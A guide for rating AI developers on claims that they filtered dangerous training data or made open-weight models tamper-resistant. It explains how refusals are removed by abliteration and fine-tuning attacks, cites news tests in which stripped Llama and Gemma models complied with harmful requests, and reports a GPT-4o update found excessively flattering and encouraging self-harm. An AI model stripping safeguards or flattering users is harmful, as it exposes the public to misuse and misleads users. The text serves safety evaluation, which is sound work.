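# How to score open-weight developers' claims about data filtering and tamper resistance when outsiders cannot verify them

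## Data filtering, tamper resistance and the rater's problem

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of these models sometimes claim that they removed dangerous material from the training data, or that they trained the model so that its safeguards still work after others modify it. Organisations that rate AI developers on safety have to decide how much credit to give these claims, usually without seeing the data or the training process.

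### What an open-weight release gives away

A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model has learned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared the weights but kept the rest private, including the training data and the training code. This is why such releases are called "open-weight". Open source, in the older sense, means that code, data and methods are all public, and without them nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch.

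A closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude stays on machines the developer controls, and users only send it text and get text back. The developer can check who its customers are, screen inputs and outputs, and cut people off. In a recent case described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse.

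None of those safeguards come with a downloaded model. Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer cannot monitor how it is used. A company can publish a content filter alongside the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done, but the filter is a separate program that users can choose not to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters for preventing accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a tool for product builders, though it acknowledges that users can trivially disable them.

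The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases of 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. Closing the download page would slow the spread but would not remove the copies people already have. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

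This matters more because the best closed models lead open-weight models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The safeguards that count for an open-weight model are therefore the ones inside its weights.

### Three kinds of built-in safeguard

Most chat models are first pretrained on a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), then trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse a request for malware still retains what it learned about malware in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues, which describes later training as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that survive underneath and revive quickly. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the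 safety gap as the difference between what an open-weight model refuses and what it can do once someone strips the safeguards. In the toolkit's tests on Llama-3 models, larger models showed more dangerous capability once the safeguards were removed.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge that a model already has. The developer trains the model to perform badly on a subject while keeping its other abilities. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and tries to leave them unchanged otherwise. Tamper-resistant training also aims to make the safeguard survive later changes to the weights by somebody else. In some versions, the developer simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model until the simulated attack stops working.

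Unlearning makes a model's answers on a subject much worse, but the knowledge may still be in the weights and merely hard to reach. Casper and colleagues think there may be fundamental limits on how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove knowledge, and outside attackers have repeatedly recovered suppressed knowledge.

In data filtering, the developer searches the training corpus before training begins and removes documents on a dangerous subject, such as virology relevant to weapons. With hundreds of millions of documents to search, the filter has to use little computation on each. O'Brien and colleagues built one in two stages. The filter first checked documents against a list of keywords and passed roughly nine in ten without further review. A small trained classifier then checked the rest, which contained several suspicious terms. The classifier used less than 1 per cent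 of the computation that went into training the model.

If the filter works, the weights never hold the knowledge, so a later user would have to teach the model the subject. But it is far from certain that a filter will work, because filters miss documents they should remove. They also remove harmless ones, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it, as it would with a search tool.

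### Fine-tuning and abliteration

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations to remove a safeguard. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes, which researchers measure in training steps (single rounds of adjustment to the weights), tokens of training text, computing power or money. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a defender can only hope to make the work laborious. The choice of unit can mislead, because an attack of several thousand steps sounds difficult but, they estimate, may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

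The most studied kind of tampering is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new text. Companies routinely use it to adapt a model to their own documents. A fine-tuning attack trains the model on harmful material, either to weaken its refusals or to restore knowledge that the developer had suppressed or left out. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this with fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

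Abliteration is narrower and needs no harmful training text. It rests on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal depended on one direction in the activations (roughly, one pattern of internal activity). Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other abilities hardly changed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that different sorts of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining an unanswerable one, do not all depend on exactly the same direction. They still share a large component, and removing it suppresses refusal broadly.

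Abliteration, whose name combines "ablation" and "obliteration", no longer requires a specialist. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published tests of abliterated models. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, the newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a freely available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 likewise complied with requests involving a chemical attack, credit card theft and child sexual abuse. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models.

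The article is good evidence that removing refusals costs almost nothing, but it gives examples rather than compliance rates and does not report whether an expert checked the answers. How dangerous the model is afterwards depends on the knowledge it already had, because abliteration removes the tendency to refuse without adding knowledge. A model without the virology knowledge would comply just as readily, but its answers would be less useful.

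That makes filtering attractive, and according to the same article, OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago suspects in the article that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. His concern is about how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, whereas for someone who has already removed the refusals, the missing knowledge is the only obstacle left.

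### Public weights, closed training

A developer who takes misuse seriously therefore has good reason to filter the training data or harden the model against tampering, and to tell people about it. Outsiders have the complete model, so they can ask it virology questions, fine-tune it and measure how long a safeguard lasts, all without permission. They could do much less with a closed model. But a claim about filtering describes the corpus, the filter and the records of the training run, which normally stay inside the company.

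Public documents do little to make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each reported looking into filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that the details and effectiveness of their methods are not publicly known. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned curating data for safety. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave it one to three sentences, those from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft a paragraph each, and IBM's a section. Some of these passages concerned later phases of training rather than the pretraining corpus. No report mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI had published tests of its model under tampering. Casper and colleagues selected the models in October 2025, so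 the count leaves out newer releases, and they caution that an omission from a report does not mean a developer did nothing.

A rater can largely judge statements about what the model does from the weights alone, without the documents. But behaviour is weak evidence about what the developer did, because different histories can produce the same behaviour. If a model answers virology questions badly, the developer may have filtered the corpus or applied unlearning afterwards, or the model may just be small, or its corpus may have held little biology to begin with. A strong virology score would not show that the developer had lied about filtering either, because the developer may have truthfully reported a filter that had little effect. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering proved ineffective.

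"Proof of training" may eventually let outsiders verify these claims. A developer would use cryptography to show that a training run followed a stated procedure, such as excluding a certain type of data, without revealing the corpus. Casper and colleagues judge that this would take too much computation for runs with trillions of data points and billions of parameters. Current research also deals mainly with simple properties, such as whether particular data was included, and many safety methods are too complex to express that way. For now, outsiders have only the developer's word and whatever tests they can run on the weights.

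### Why a points system forces a decision

A rating compares developers on a fixed set of questions and converts the answers into scores, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does for nine companies. A journalist can write that a company says it filtered its data and that nobody outside has confirmed it, but a rater has to score the claim. If data filtering is worth five points, the rater must give two sentences in a model card a number from zero to five, and a blank counts as zero in the total.

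The rater also has to compare that number with other developers' scores. One developer may have published its filter and let outsiders attack the result, another may have written the two sentences, and a third may have filtered thoroughly and never mentioned it. In scoring the second developer, the rater ranks it against the other two, and so decides how far to believe a company about work that nobody else has seen. A rater who has not thought about this decision will still make it, and will probably make it differently from one company to the next.

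A rater can settle the matter in advance with one of three rules:

- **Credit the stated practice:** the developer earns the points by stating publicly that it filtered the data or trained the model to resist tampering.
- **Require independent attack results:** the developer earns the points only when people whom it neither employs nor directs have published a tampering test that the safeguard withstood.
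- **Discount by evidence:** the developer earns a share of the points that rises with the strength of the evidence behind its statement.

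## Recording exactly what a developer has claimed

Whichever scoring rule a rater adopts, they should first write down what the developer claimed, about which model and in which document. Developers' statements are usually short, and a single sentence in a model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model) can contain several claims, or fewer than it seems to.

### Practice, effect and durability

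In a typical sentence, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" intended to reduce the likelihood of its models producing harmful content. The statement that Google filtered its data is a practice claim, which is a claim about what the developer did. An effect claim describes the result in the released model, for instance that it knows little virology. The sentence gives the filter's purpose but doesn't say whether harmful output became rarer, so it makes no effect claim. It also makes no durability claim, which would add that the effect survives tampering up to some budget, such as a certain number of tokens of virology text.

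Each kind of claim needs different evidence. The developer holds the evidence for a practice claim. Outsiders can test an effect claim on the released weights, ideally by comparing them with a similar model trained on the same data without the filter. Testing a durability claim requires attacking the model, and the result covers only the attack methods and budgets tried.

A true practice claim can accompany a false durability claim. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of some models' training data. The filtered models became worse at modelling viral proteins and stayed about as good on other proteins, so both the practice and the effect were real. But fine-tuning on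 the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. A developer who released such a model could truthfully claim to have filtered the data, but a claim that the safeguard resists tampering would be false for any attacker who had the sequences and could spend $80 on computing.

A developer can also carry out a practice without getting the expected effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on attacking its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, reports that the company roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when training the model. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. The paper discusses this under the heading of filtering, but the comparison concerns reduced use of certain datasets and does not isolate the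 effect of the separate filter for weapons-related material. A rater who records both practices as "data filtering" will attribute the result to the wrong one.

### A form with nine fields

A rater can keep the claims separate by filling in the same form for every model. In the last field, the rater records the developer's exact words and marks each phrase as practice, effect or durability.

| Field | What the rater enters |
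|---|---|
| Filtered domain | The subject removed, as narrowly as the developer defines it |
| Training stages covered | Pretraining, later stages, or both |
| Filter type and threshold | Keyword list, classifier or both, and the score at which a document is out |
| Share of data removed | Percentage of documents or tokens |
| How misses were measured | Any check on the documents that the filter let through |
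| Attack budget survived | Method of attack, with steps, tokens, compute or money |
| Who tested | The developer, its contractors, or people it neither employs nor directs |
| Model version | Exact release, size and checkpoint |
| Where it is stated | Document, section, date and quotation |

"Harmful content" is too broad for the domain field. Maiwald and colleagues show how narrow an entry can be by defining six nested sets of proteins, from all viral proteins and their close relatives, through the proteins of viruses that infect humans, down to those of influenza A alone. A developer who removed only influenza A proteins and one who removed all viral proteins could both write that they had filtered viral data. Protein databases label each sequence by organism, so these boundaries are easy to state. Web pages have no such labels, so the domain of a text filter is in practice whatever its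 keywords and classifier catch, which is one reason to ask for the filter type as well.

The stages matter because later training can put back what an earlier filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues identify the filter used at each stage in the names of their released models. One name indicates a strong filter in pretraining and a weaker one in annealing, the closing phase of pretraining, while another indicates a single filter throughout. Their list of models also gives the type of filter and marks which models received circuit breaking. It includes an unfiltered baseline of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, which provides the comparison needed for a claim about the filter's effect. These are research models, and a company with a commercial corpus may not want to disclose as much, but the list shows that a developer who kept records can easily fill in most of the form.

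The filter's threshold, the share of the corpus it removed and the dangerous text it missed are best recorded together. A stricter threshold lets less dangerous text through but removes more harmless text. A rater cannot judge either error from the share removed, because a filter that deletes 5 per cent of a corpus may have deleted the wrong documents. To estimate the misses, somebody has to examine a sample of the documents that passed the filter.

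Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which describes the released version. They concentrated on this larger model, so their results may not apply to gpt-oss-20b.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains one of the more specific filtering claims from a large company. OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters" from GPT-4o. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The claim specifies a subject, a training stage, and an earlier model whose documents might describe the filter.

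The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) partly describes the filtering. OpenAI used its Moderation API (a service that flags harmful text) and safety classifiers to remove unwanted data. A single sentence covers all the targets, which were child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. This roughly identifies the filter type, but the card gives no threshold, share of data removed or miss rate for any of these targets. OpenAI also reused the filters on newer text, since GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. How well filters built for the first corpus worked on the second is also unknown.

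Raters could easily overlook OpenAI's caution in the GPT-4o card that filtering alone cannot address "nuanced and context-specific harms" and that most of its effective mitigations come after pretraining. Those later mitigations stay in place on a closed model like GPT-4o but not on gpt-oss, which therefore depends more on filtering than OpenAI originally intended.

OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, so the rater should record that OpenAI disclaims durability for its refusal training. OpenAI does claim that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold even after its own adversarial fine-tuning. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This claim sets an upper limit on the attacked model's capability, but it doesn't show how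 difficult it is to undo the filter, because an attacker might restore everything the filter removed and still end up below the threshold.

### Google's Gemma reports

The Gemma 3 sentence about "considerable safety filtering" appears next to a list of content that Google does not want its models to produce, including child sexual abuse material, personal information, hate speech, dangerous or malicious content, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Weapons-related virology could count as dangerous content. But Google could have written the same sentence about a filter that mainly caught pornography, so a rater cannot tell from the wording whether the filter removed virology.

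Google is no more specific in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It describes filtering the pretraining data to remove benchmark questions, to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and to reduce recitation (repeating training text word for word). In a later section, it adds that it removed certain personal information and other sensitive data. The second aim concerns the model's output, and a model can produce polite output while still containing a great deal of knowledge about virology.

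Google also reports that Gemma 4 models of every size produced "minimal policy violations" in its own tests, and specifies that it tested without external safety filters. This is an effect claim, but it covers only whether the released model's answers comply with content policies. A rater can infer little from it about how the model would behave after someone fine-tuned it.

The completed forms for the two companies look like this:

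| Field | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered domain | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | No dangerous subject named |
| Training stages covered | Pretraining | Pretraining, plus a filter on unsafe outputs in post-training data |
| Filter type and threshold | Moderation service and classifiers; threshold blank | Blank |
| Share of data removed | Blank | Blank |
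| How misses were measured | Blank | Blank |
| Attack budget survived | Blank for the filter; below "High" after OpenAI's own fine-tuning | Blank |
| Who tested | OpenAI | Google, on unmodified models |
| Model version | Released version in the card, near-final checkpoint in the attack paper | One statement for five sizes, 2.3 to 31 billion parameters |
| Where it is stated | Model card, section 2.4, August 2025, with details in the GPT-4o card | Technical report, sections 2.4, 3 and 5.2, 2026 |

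Developers fill in some of the form's practice fields and leave the rest empty, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the details of developers' filtering methods and their effectiveness "are not publicly known". Özcan and colleagues similarly complain that, without transparency and common standards, outsiders cannot verify that a company has implemented its safety framework or that the framework works. The institute has also published an example checklist for summarising how a developer manages the risks of an open-weight release, and a rater could borrow questions from it when asking companies for the missing entries.

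### Llama 3, Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Some claims reach a rater only through other people's citations, as with Meta's Llama 3 paper. Maiwald and colleagues cite it among production models when they describe filtering as a way to remove information relevant to a dual-use capability (one that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes). The UK AI Security Institute lists Meta among developers that "have reported investigating" the filtering of harmful content, which is a weaker claim than having filtered it. Neither source quotes Meta's wording or names the subject that Meta filtered.

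Second-hand citations like these can also overstate a developer's claim. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 Gemma paper for the same point, but in the relevant sentence of the Gemma 3 report, Google names no dual-use subject. A rater should therefore mark Llama 3 as a second-hand practice claim and leave the domain, threshold, share and misses fields blank until Meta's own sentence is in the record.

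The record for the two biology models is also second-hand, but the domain is much clearer. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A biologist can check whether that exclusion covers any given virus, and it does not cover viruses that infect only bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded "a large set of viral proteins". That phrase identifies the subject but not which viral proteins stayed in, so the rater would need the list from the developers' own paper.

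Maiwald and colleagues also report that filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting how mutations change viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. ESM3's developers measured this themselves. Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. The rater can record a clear filtering practice for Evo 2 but should note that there is no baseline for measuring the size of its effect.

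### Filters that serve other purposes

Developers filter their data for many reasons, and model cards often group these under the word "safety". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the developers' safety work and heads the relevant section "Safety Pretraining Data Filtering". The section describes removing duplicates to reduce memorisation, stripping out personal data, and removing content that is not safe for work. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. A rater who read only the heading would credit the developers with a filter for dangerous knowledge that the report describes as still to come.

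Quality filtering is even further from what the rater is looking for. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing mass-produced and templated web pages to avoid model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models train on machine-generated text. DeepSeek also prioritised scientific papers and technical reports. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, describes a classifier that picks out informative pages from data of otherwise middling or low quality. Judging by their purpose, filters like these may even raise the amount of hazardous science in a corpus, since they favour documents such as good virology papers. Neither paper gives figures on hazardous content in its description of the data.

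A filter's purpose determines how the rater records it. If a filter targets sexual content, privacy, duplicates, benchmark questions or quality, it may deserve credit elsewhere in an index, but the rater leaves the filtered domain blank here. A mixed statement such as the one in the GPT-4o card counts because OpenAI names CBRN among the targets, but the rater should note that any figure for the whole filter would give little information about the CBRN part.

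### Open-weight releases in 2026

The entries below apply the form to six open-weight models from 2026. "Not checked" means someone still has to read the model's own technical documentation before entering "no claim".

| Model | Filtering for dangerous knowledge | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No claim | No claim |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No claim in the data section, which refers back to DeepSeek-V3 | No claim found; no safety section in the list of contents |
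| Muse Glimmer | No claim in the model card | No claim in the model card |
| Kimi K3 | Not checked | Not checked |
| GLM-5.3 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked |

Muse Glimmer is Meta's 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of Meta's model card, describes three measures that Meta took during training. Meta fine-tuned the model on examples of safe behaviour, used reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to discourage policy violations, and taught it to handle private information appropriately. These measures all shape the model's behaviour, and Meta does not mention removing any subject from the training data.

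Meta reports that Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, against 43.5 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 33.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Meta concludes that the model is roughly in line with others of its size and unlikely to enable new threats. This is a claim about the released model's capability, and Meta supports it by comparing the model with its rivals, not by citing a data filter. The rater should record the scores without guessing which practice produced them.

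Copies of model cards make the last field of the form harder to fill in. For example, NVIDIA also hosts a card for Muse Glimmer, where it states that it neither owns nor developed the model. A description that appears only on a host's page is not the developer's claim, so the record should name whoever wrote it.

The Kimi K3 launch post (Kimi, 2026) attributes part of the model's improvement to "refined training and data recipes" and promises more detail in a technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, published that report together with the weights. Launch posts are advertisements and seldom describe data filters, so a rater who had read only the post could not fairly write "no claim". A rater also could not fairly write "no claim" for GLM-5.3 after reading only the GLM-5 report,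 because that report describes an earlier model and the developers may have changed the data since.

Developers also often describe their data by reference to an earlier model. DeepSeek writes that it "largely" follows the preprocessing of DeepSeek-V3. Google describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, the GLM-5 team built on the data pipeline of GLM-4.5, and OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters. The rater has to read the older document. If it contains a filtering claim, the rater records that claim as inherited and includes the developer's qualifier, because a developer that writes "largely" or "similar" may have dropped the filtering step.

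### How to record silence

When a developer has written nothing about filtering or tamper resistance, the correct entry is "no claim found", followed by the documents the rater read and the date. The rater has no evidence to support an entry of "does not filter". Casper and colleagues give the same caveat about their count of technical reports.

In the gpt-oss model card's paragraph on pretraining data, OpenAI mentions the CBRN filters but not the reduced use of biology datasets, which Wallace and colleagues report in their paper. A rater who read only that paragraph and assumed it was complete would have wrongly recorded that OpenAI took no other step to limit biological knowledge.

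A developer may stay silent because it regards its data pipeline as a trade secret, because it worries that a list of removed topics would show attackers what to put back, or because it has done nothing. The record cannot show which reason applies, and it should not include a guess based on the company's general reputation. The scoring rule determines how many points a silent developer receives.

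The same applies to individual fields. A blank does not mean that OpenAI removed little data, in the case of "share of data removed", or that Google's Gemma 4 failed an attack, in the case of "attack budget survived". A rater can ask the developer about blank fields. The rater then records any reply as a new claim, with its own date and source, because it is still only the company's word.

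## Checking whether dangerous data was really filtered out

After recording a filtering claim, a rater who has the weights can test the claim by asking the model questions about the filtered domain, measuring how well it predicts text on the subject, looking for traces of particular documents, and measuring how quickly it relearns the missing material. These tests give only indirect evidence about the training corpus, and getting more direct evidence requires the developer's cooperation.

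### Questions on the filtered domain

The standard biology test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. It covers subjects such as dual-use virology and is a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. A model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25 per cent by guessing.

A model without the knowledge can still score far above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and each model still got more than half right. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test. A filtered model can use the same shortcuts, which makes its filter look less effective than it was. The model with the strongest filter scored 49 per cent on those 405 questions and 35 per cent on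 the other 868.

O'Brien and colleagues corrected for this with two versions of the test. The "robust" version keeps only the 868 questions without obvious shortcuts. The "cloze" version never shows the model the answer options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. On the cloze version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

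The version of WMDP-Bio can change how two models compare. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by nine points on the robust questions, but both scored about 36 per cent on the cloze version. Raters should therefore find out which version each developer ran before comparing their scores.

Two other explanations for a low score are easier to deal with. The filter might have removed examples of multiple-choice tests, leaving the model bad at the format. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, and both improved by only about two points. A chat model might also know the answer but refuse to give it. The rater can test the version from before refusal training, if the developer has published it, or remove the refusals by abliteration. Cloze scoring largely avoids the problem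 because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

### Prediction loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their loss measures how badly they do it. For a text of *n* tokens, the average loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that has read a lot of virology should have a lower loss on an unfamiliar virology paper than one that has read none. This test needs no exam questions, and there are no answer options to exploit.

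Maiwald and colleagues used it on their protein models. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and changed the loss on other proteins by less than 0.01 nats.

Filtering can have a large average effect but barely affect some subjects. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the total damage among the virus families with enough test sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, removing every viral protein from the training data made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. An outsider who ran only the influenza test would have wrongly concluded that there was no filter. In models smaller than 650 million parameters, filtering had no statistically significant effect on the mutation test even when averaged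 over all viruses.

A rater who measures a commercial language model's loss on the filtered domain should use texts from many parts of that domain. They should also calculate the loss per character, because developers split text into tokens differently. The most useful figure is the difference between the model's loss on virology and its loss on other technical writing, since a model that predicts everything badly will predict virology badly too.

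### Traces of particular documents

Membership inference tests whether a given document was in the training data. A rater could collect papers that a virology filter should have caught and check whether the model predicts any of them suspiciously well. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a low loss on a single text as the usual signal that a model has memorised it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that in language models of up to 1 billion parameters, memorisation of a document was highest just after the model had trained on it and then gradually declined. The paper measured memorisation as the average loss on texts held back from training minus the loss on the document. Memorisation also seemed weaker for documents that came near the end of training. Choi and colleagues could see the peak because they had checkpoints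 from throughout the training run, whereas an outsider usually has only the final weights.

Membership inference is also poorly suited to checking filtering claims, because it cannot reliably show that data was absent. If a model shows no sign of having memorised a paper, the paper may not have been in the training data, or it may have appeared once and left no detectable trace. A positive result is more informative but still ambiguous, because the training data may have included other web pages that quote the paper. Even a certain match would prove only that the filter missed a document, and every filter misses some. The test is most useful for checking a very specific claim, such as that the developer completely removed a named database.

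### The speed of relearning

Fine-tuning tends to restore suppressed knowledge quickly, but it has to teach a model from scratch anything that was missing from its training data. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining.

In the same study, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A rater can repeat this test without handling hazardous material. If a model gets much better at virology after training on articles about other subjects, it must already have had the knowledge.

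An open-book exam can also tell the two safeguards apart. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. Filtered models did well, but filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even though the answer was in the prompt.

The first two rows of this table summarise those experiments, and the last two are what one would expect from how the methods work.

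| Reason for a low score | With the answer in the prompt | After fine-tuning on unrelated text | After fine-tuning on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Does well | No change | Improves slowly |
| Circuit breaking | Does badly | Improves quickly | Improves quickly |
| Refusal training | May still refuse | Refusals may weaken | Refusals weaken quickly |
| Weak training | Probably does well | Probably no change | Probably improves slowly |

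The evidence for using relearning speed as a diagnostic comes only from research models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were fairly small, were trained on mainly English text and had no chat training. A much larger commercial model might learn a new subject faster because it has more knowledge of related subjects.

Maiwald and colleagues' results also show that quick relearning doesn't rule out a filter. Their two smallest filtered models, with 8 and 35 million parameters, had caught up with the unfiltered versions by the first measurement, within about 500 steps. For a large language model, I would treat quick relearning as a good reason to doubt that the knowledge was ever missing, and slow relearning as weak support for the developer's claim.

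### The missing unfiltered twin

Filtering and weak training have the same entries in the table, so an outsider could easily confuse them. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the robust questions, against 65 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They attribute such gaps to their model's much shorter training and lack of tuning. Their filters lowered the score by only about nine points. Anyone comparing the unfiltered model with Llama might have concluded that it had been filtered very effectively.

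Scores on other subjects can rule out general weakness as the explanation for a low virology score. If a model matches its rivals in law and chemistry and falls behind only in virology, the cause is specific to virology. That cause could be filtering, but it could also be unlearning or a corpus that happened to contain little biology.

To separate these explanations, the rater needs an unfiltered twin, a model with the same design and amount of training, trained on the same corpus before filtering. Any difference between the twins beyond the random variation between training runs is then the effect of the filter. O'Brien et al. and Maiwald et al. both trained such twins, so their results are more informative than any test of a single released model.

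Maiwald and colleagues criticize the fine-tuning study of the DNA model Evo 2 because it had no unfiltered twin of the model to compare against. Evo 2 improved after training on the excluded virus genomes, perhaps because the training restored ability that the filter had removed. But most models improve at a subject with more training on it, so the filter may have had little effect. The improvement doesn't show how much ability the filter removed or what share of it the training restored.

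Developers have good reasons not to train an unfiltered twin. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and a commercial developer would have to pay for a far larger training run twice. It would also have to create the model it was trying to avoid. A cheaper alternative is to train two small models on samples of the real corpus, one with the filter and one without. This comparison would probably understate the filter's effect on the full-sized model, because the effect grew with model size in Maiwald and colleagues' study. Outsiders can't run either test, because only the developer has the corpus.

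### Publishing the filter and opening the corpus

Outsiders can often check little without details of the filter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which looks at how people misuse open-weight video models, reports that nobody could critically assess Alibaba's filtering of sexual content because the company had published too little about it.

O'Brien and colleagues show how much a developer can publish. They released the filter's code and described how they compiled its 6,178 keywords. On documents they had already labelled, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the targets, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were real targets, depending on the test set. The filter that used only keywords removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A published sample of the keywords helps explain the false alarms, since it includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory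 b cells". They kept the removed documents private, so a developer can publish a filter without releasing the dangerous texts.

With this information, a rater can judge whether the filter is any good. But published code doesn't prove that the developer ran it on the corpus that trained the released model. An auditor with access to the corpus could check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions full access for auditors before release as an option for developers of open-weight models.

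The auditor would do better to run an independent classifier over the whole corpus and read what it flags than to rely on a random sample. If none of *n* randomly chosen documents is dangerous, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the dangerous share of the corpus is below about 3/*n*. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents, so a clean sample of 10,000 would still allow for up to 123,000 dangerous ones, about five times as many as in the collection they used to attack their own models. Their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, so running a classifier over a corpus of that size is practical.

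### Proving which data trained the model

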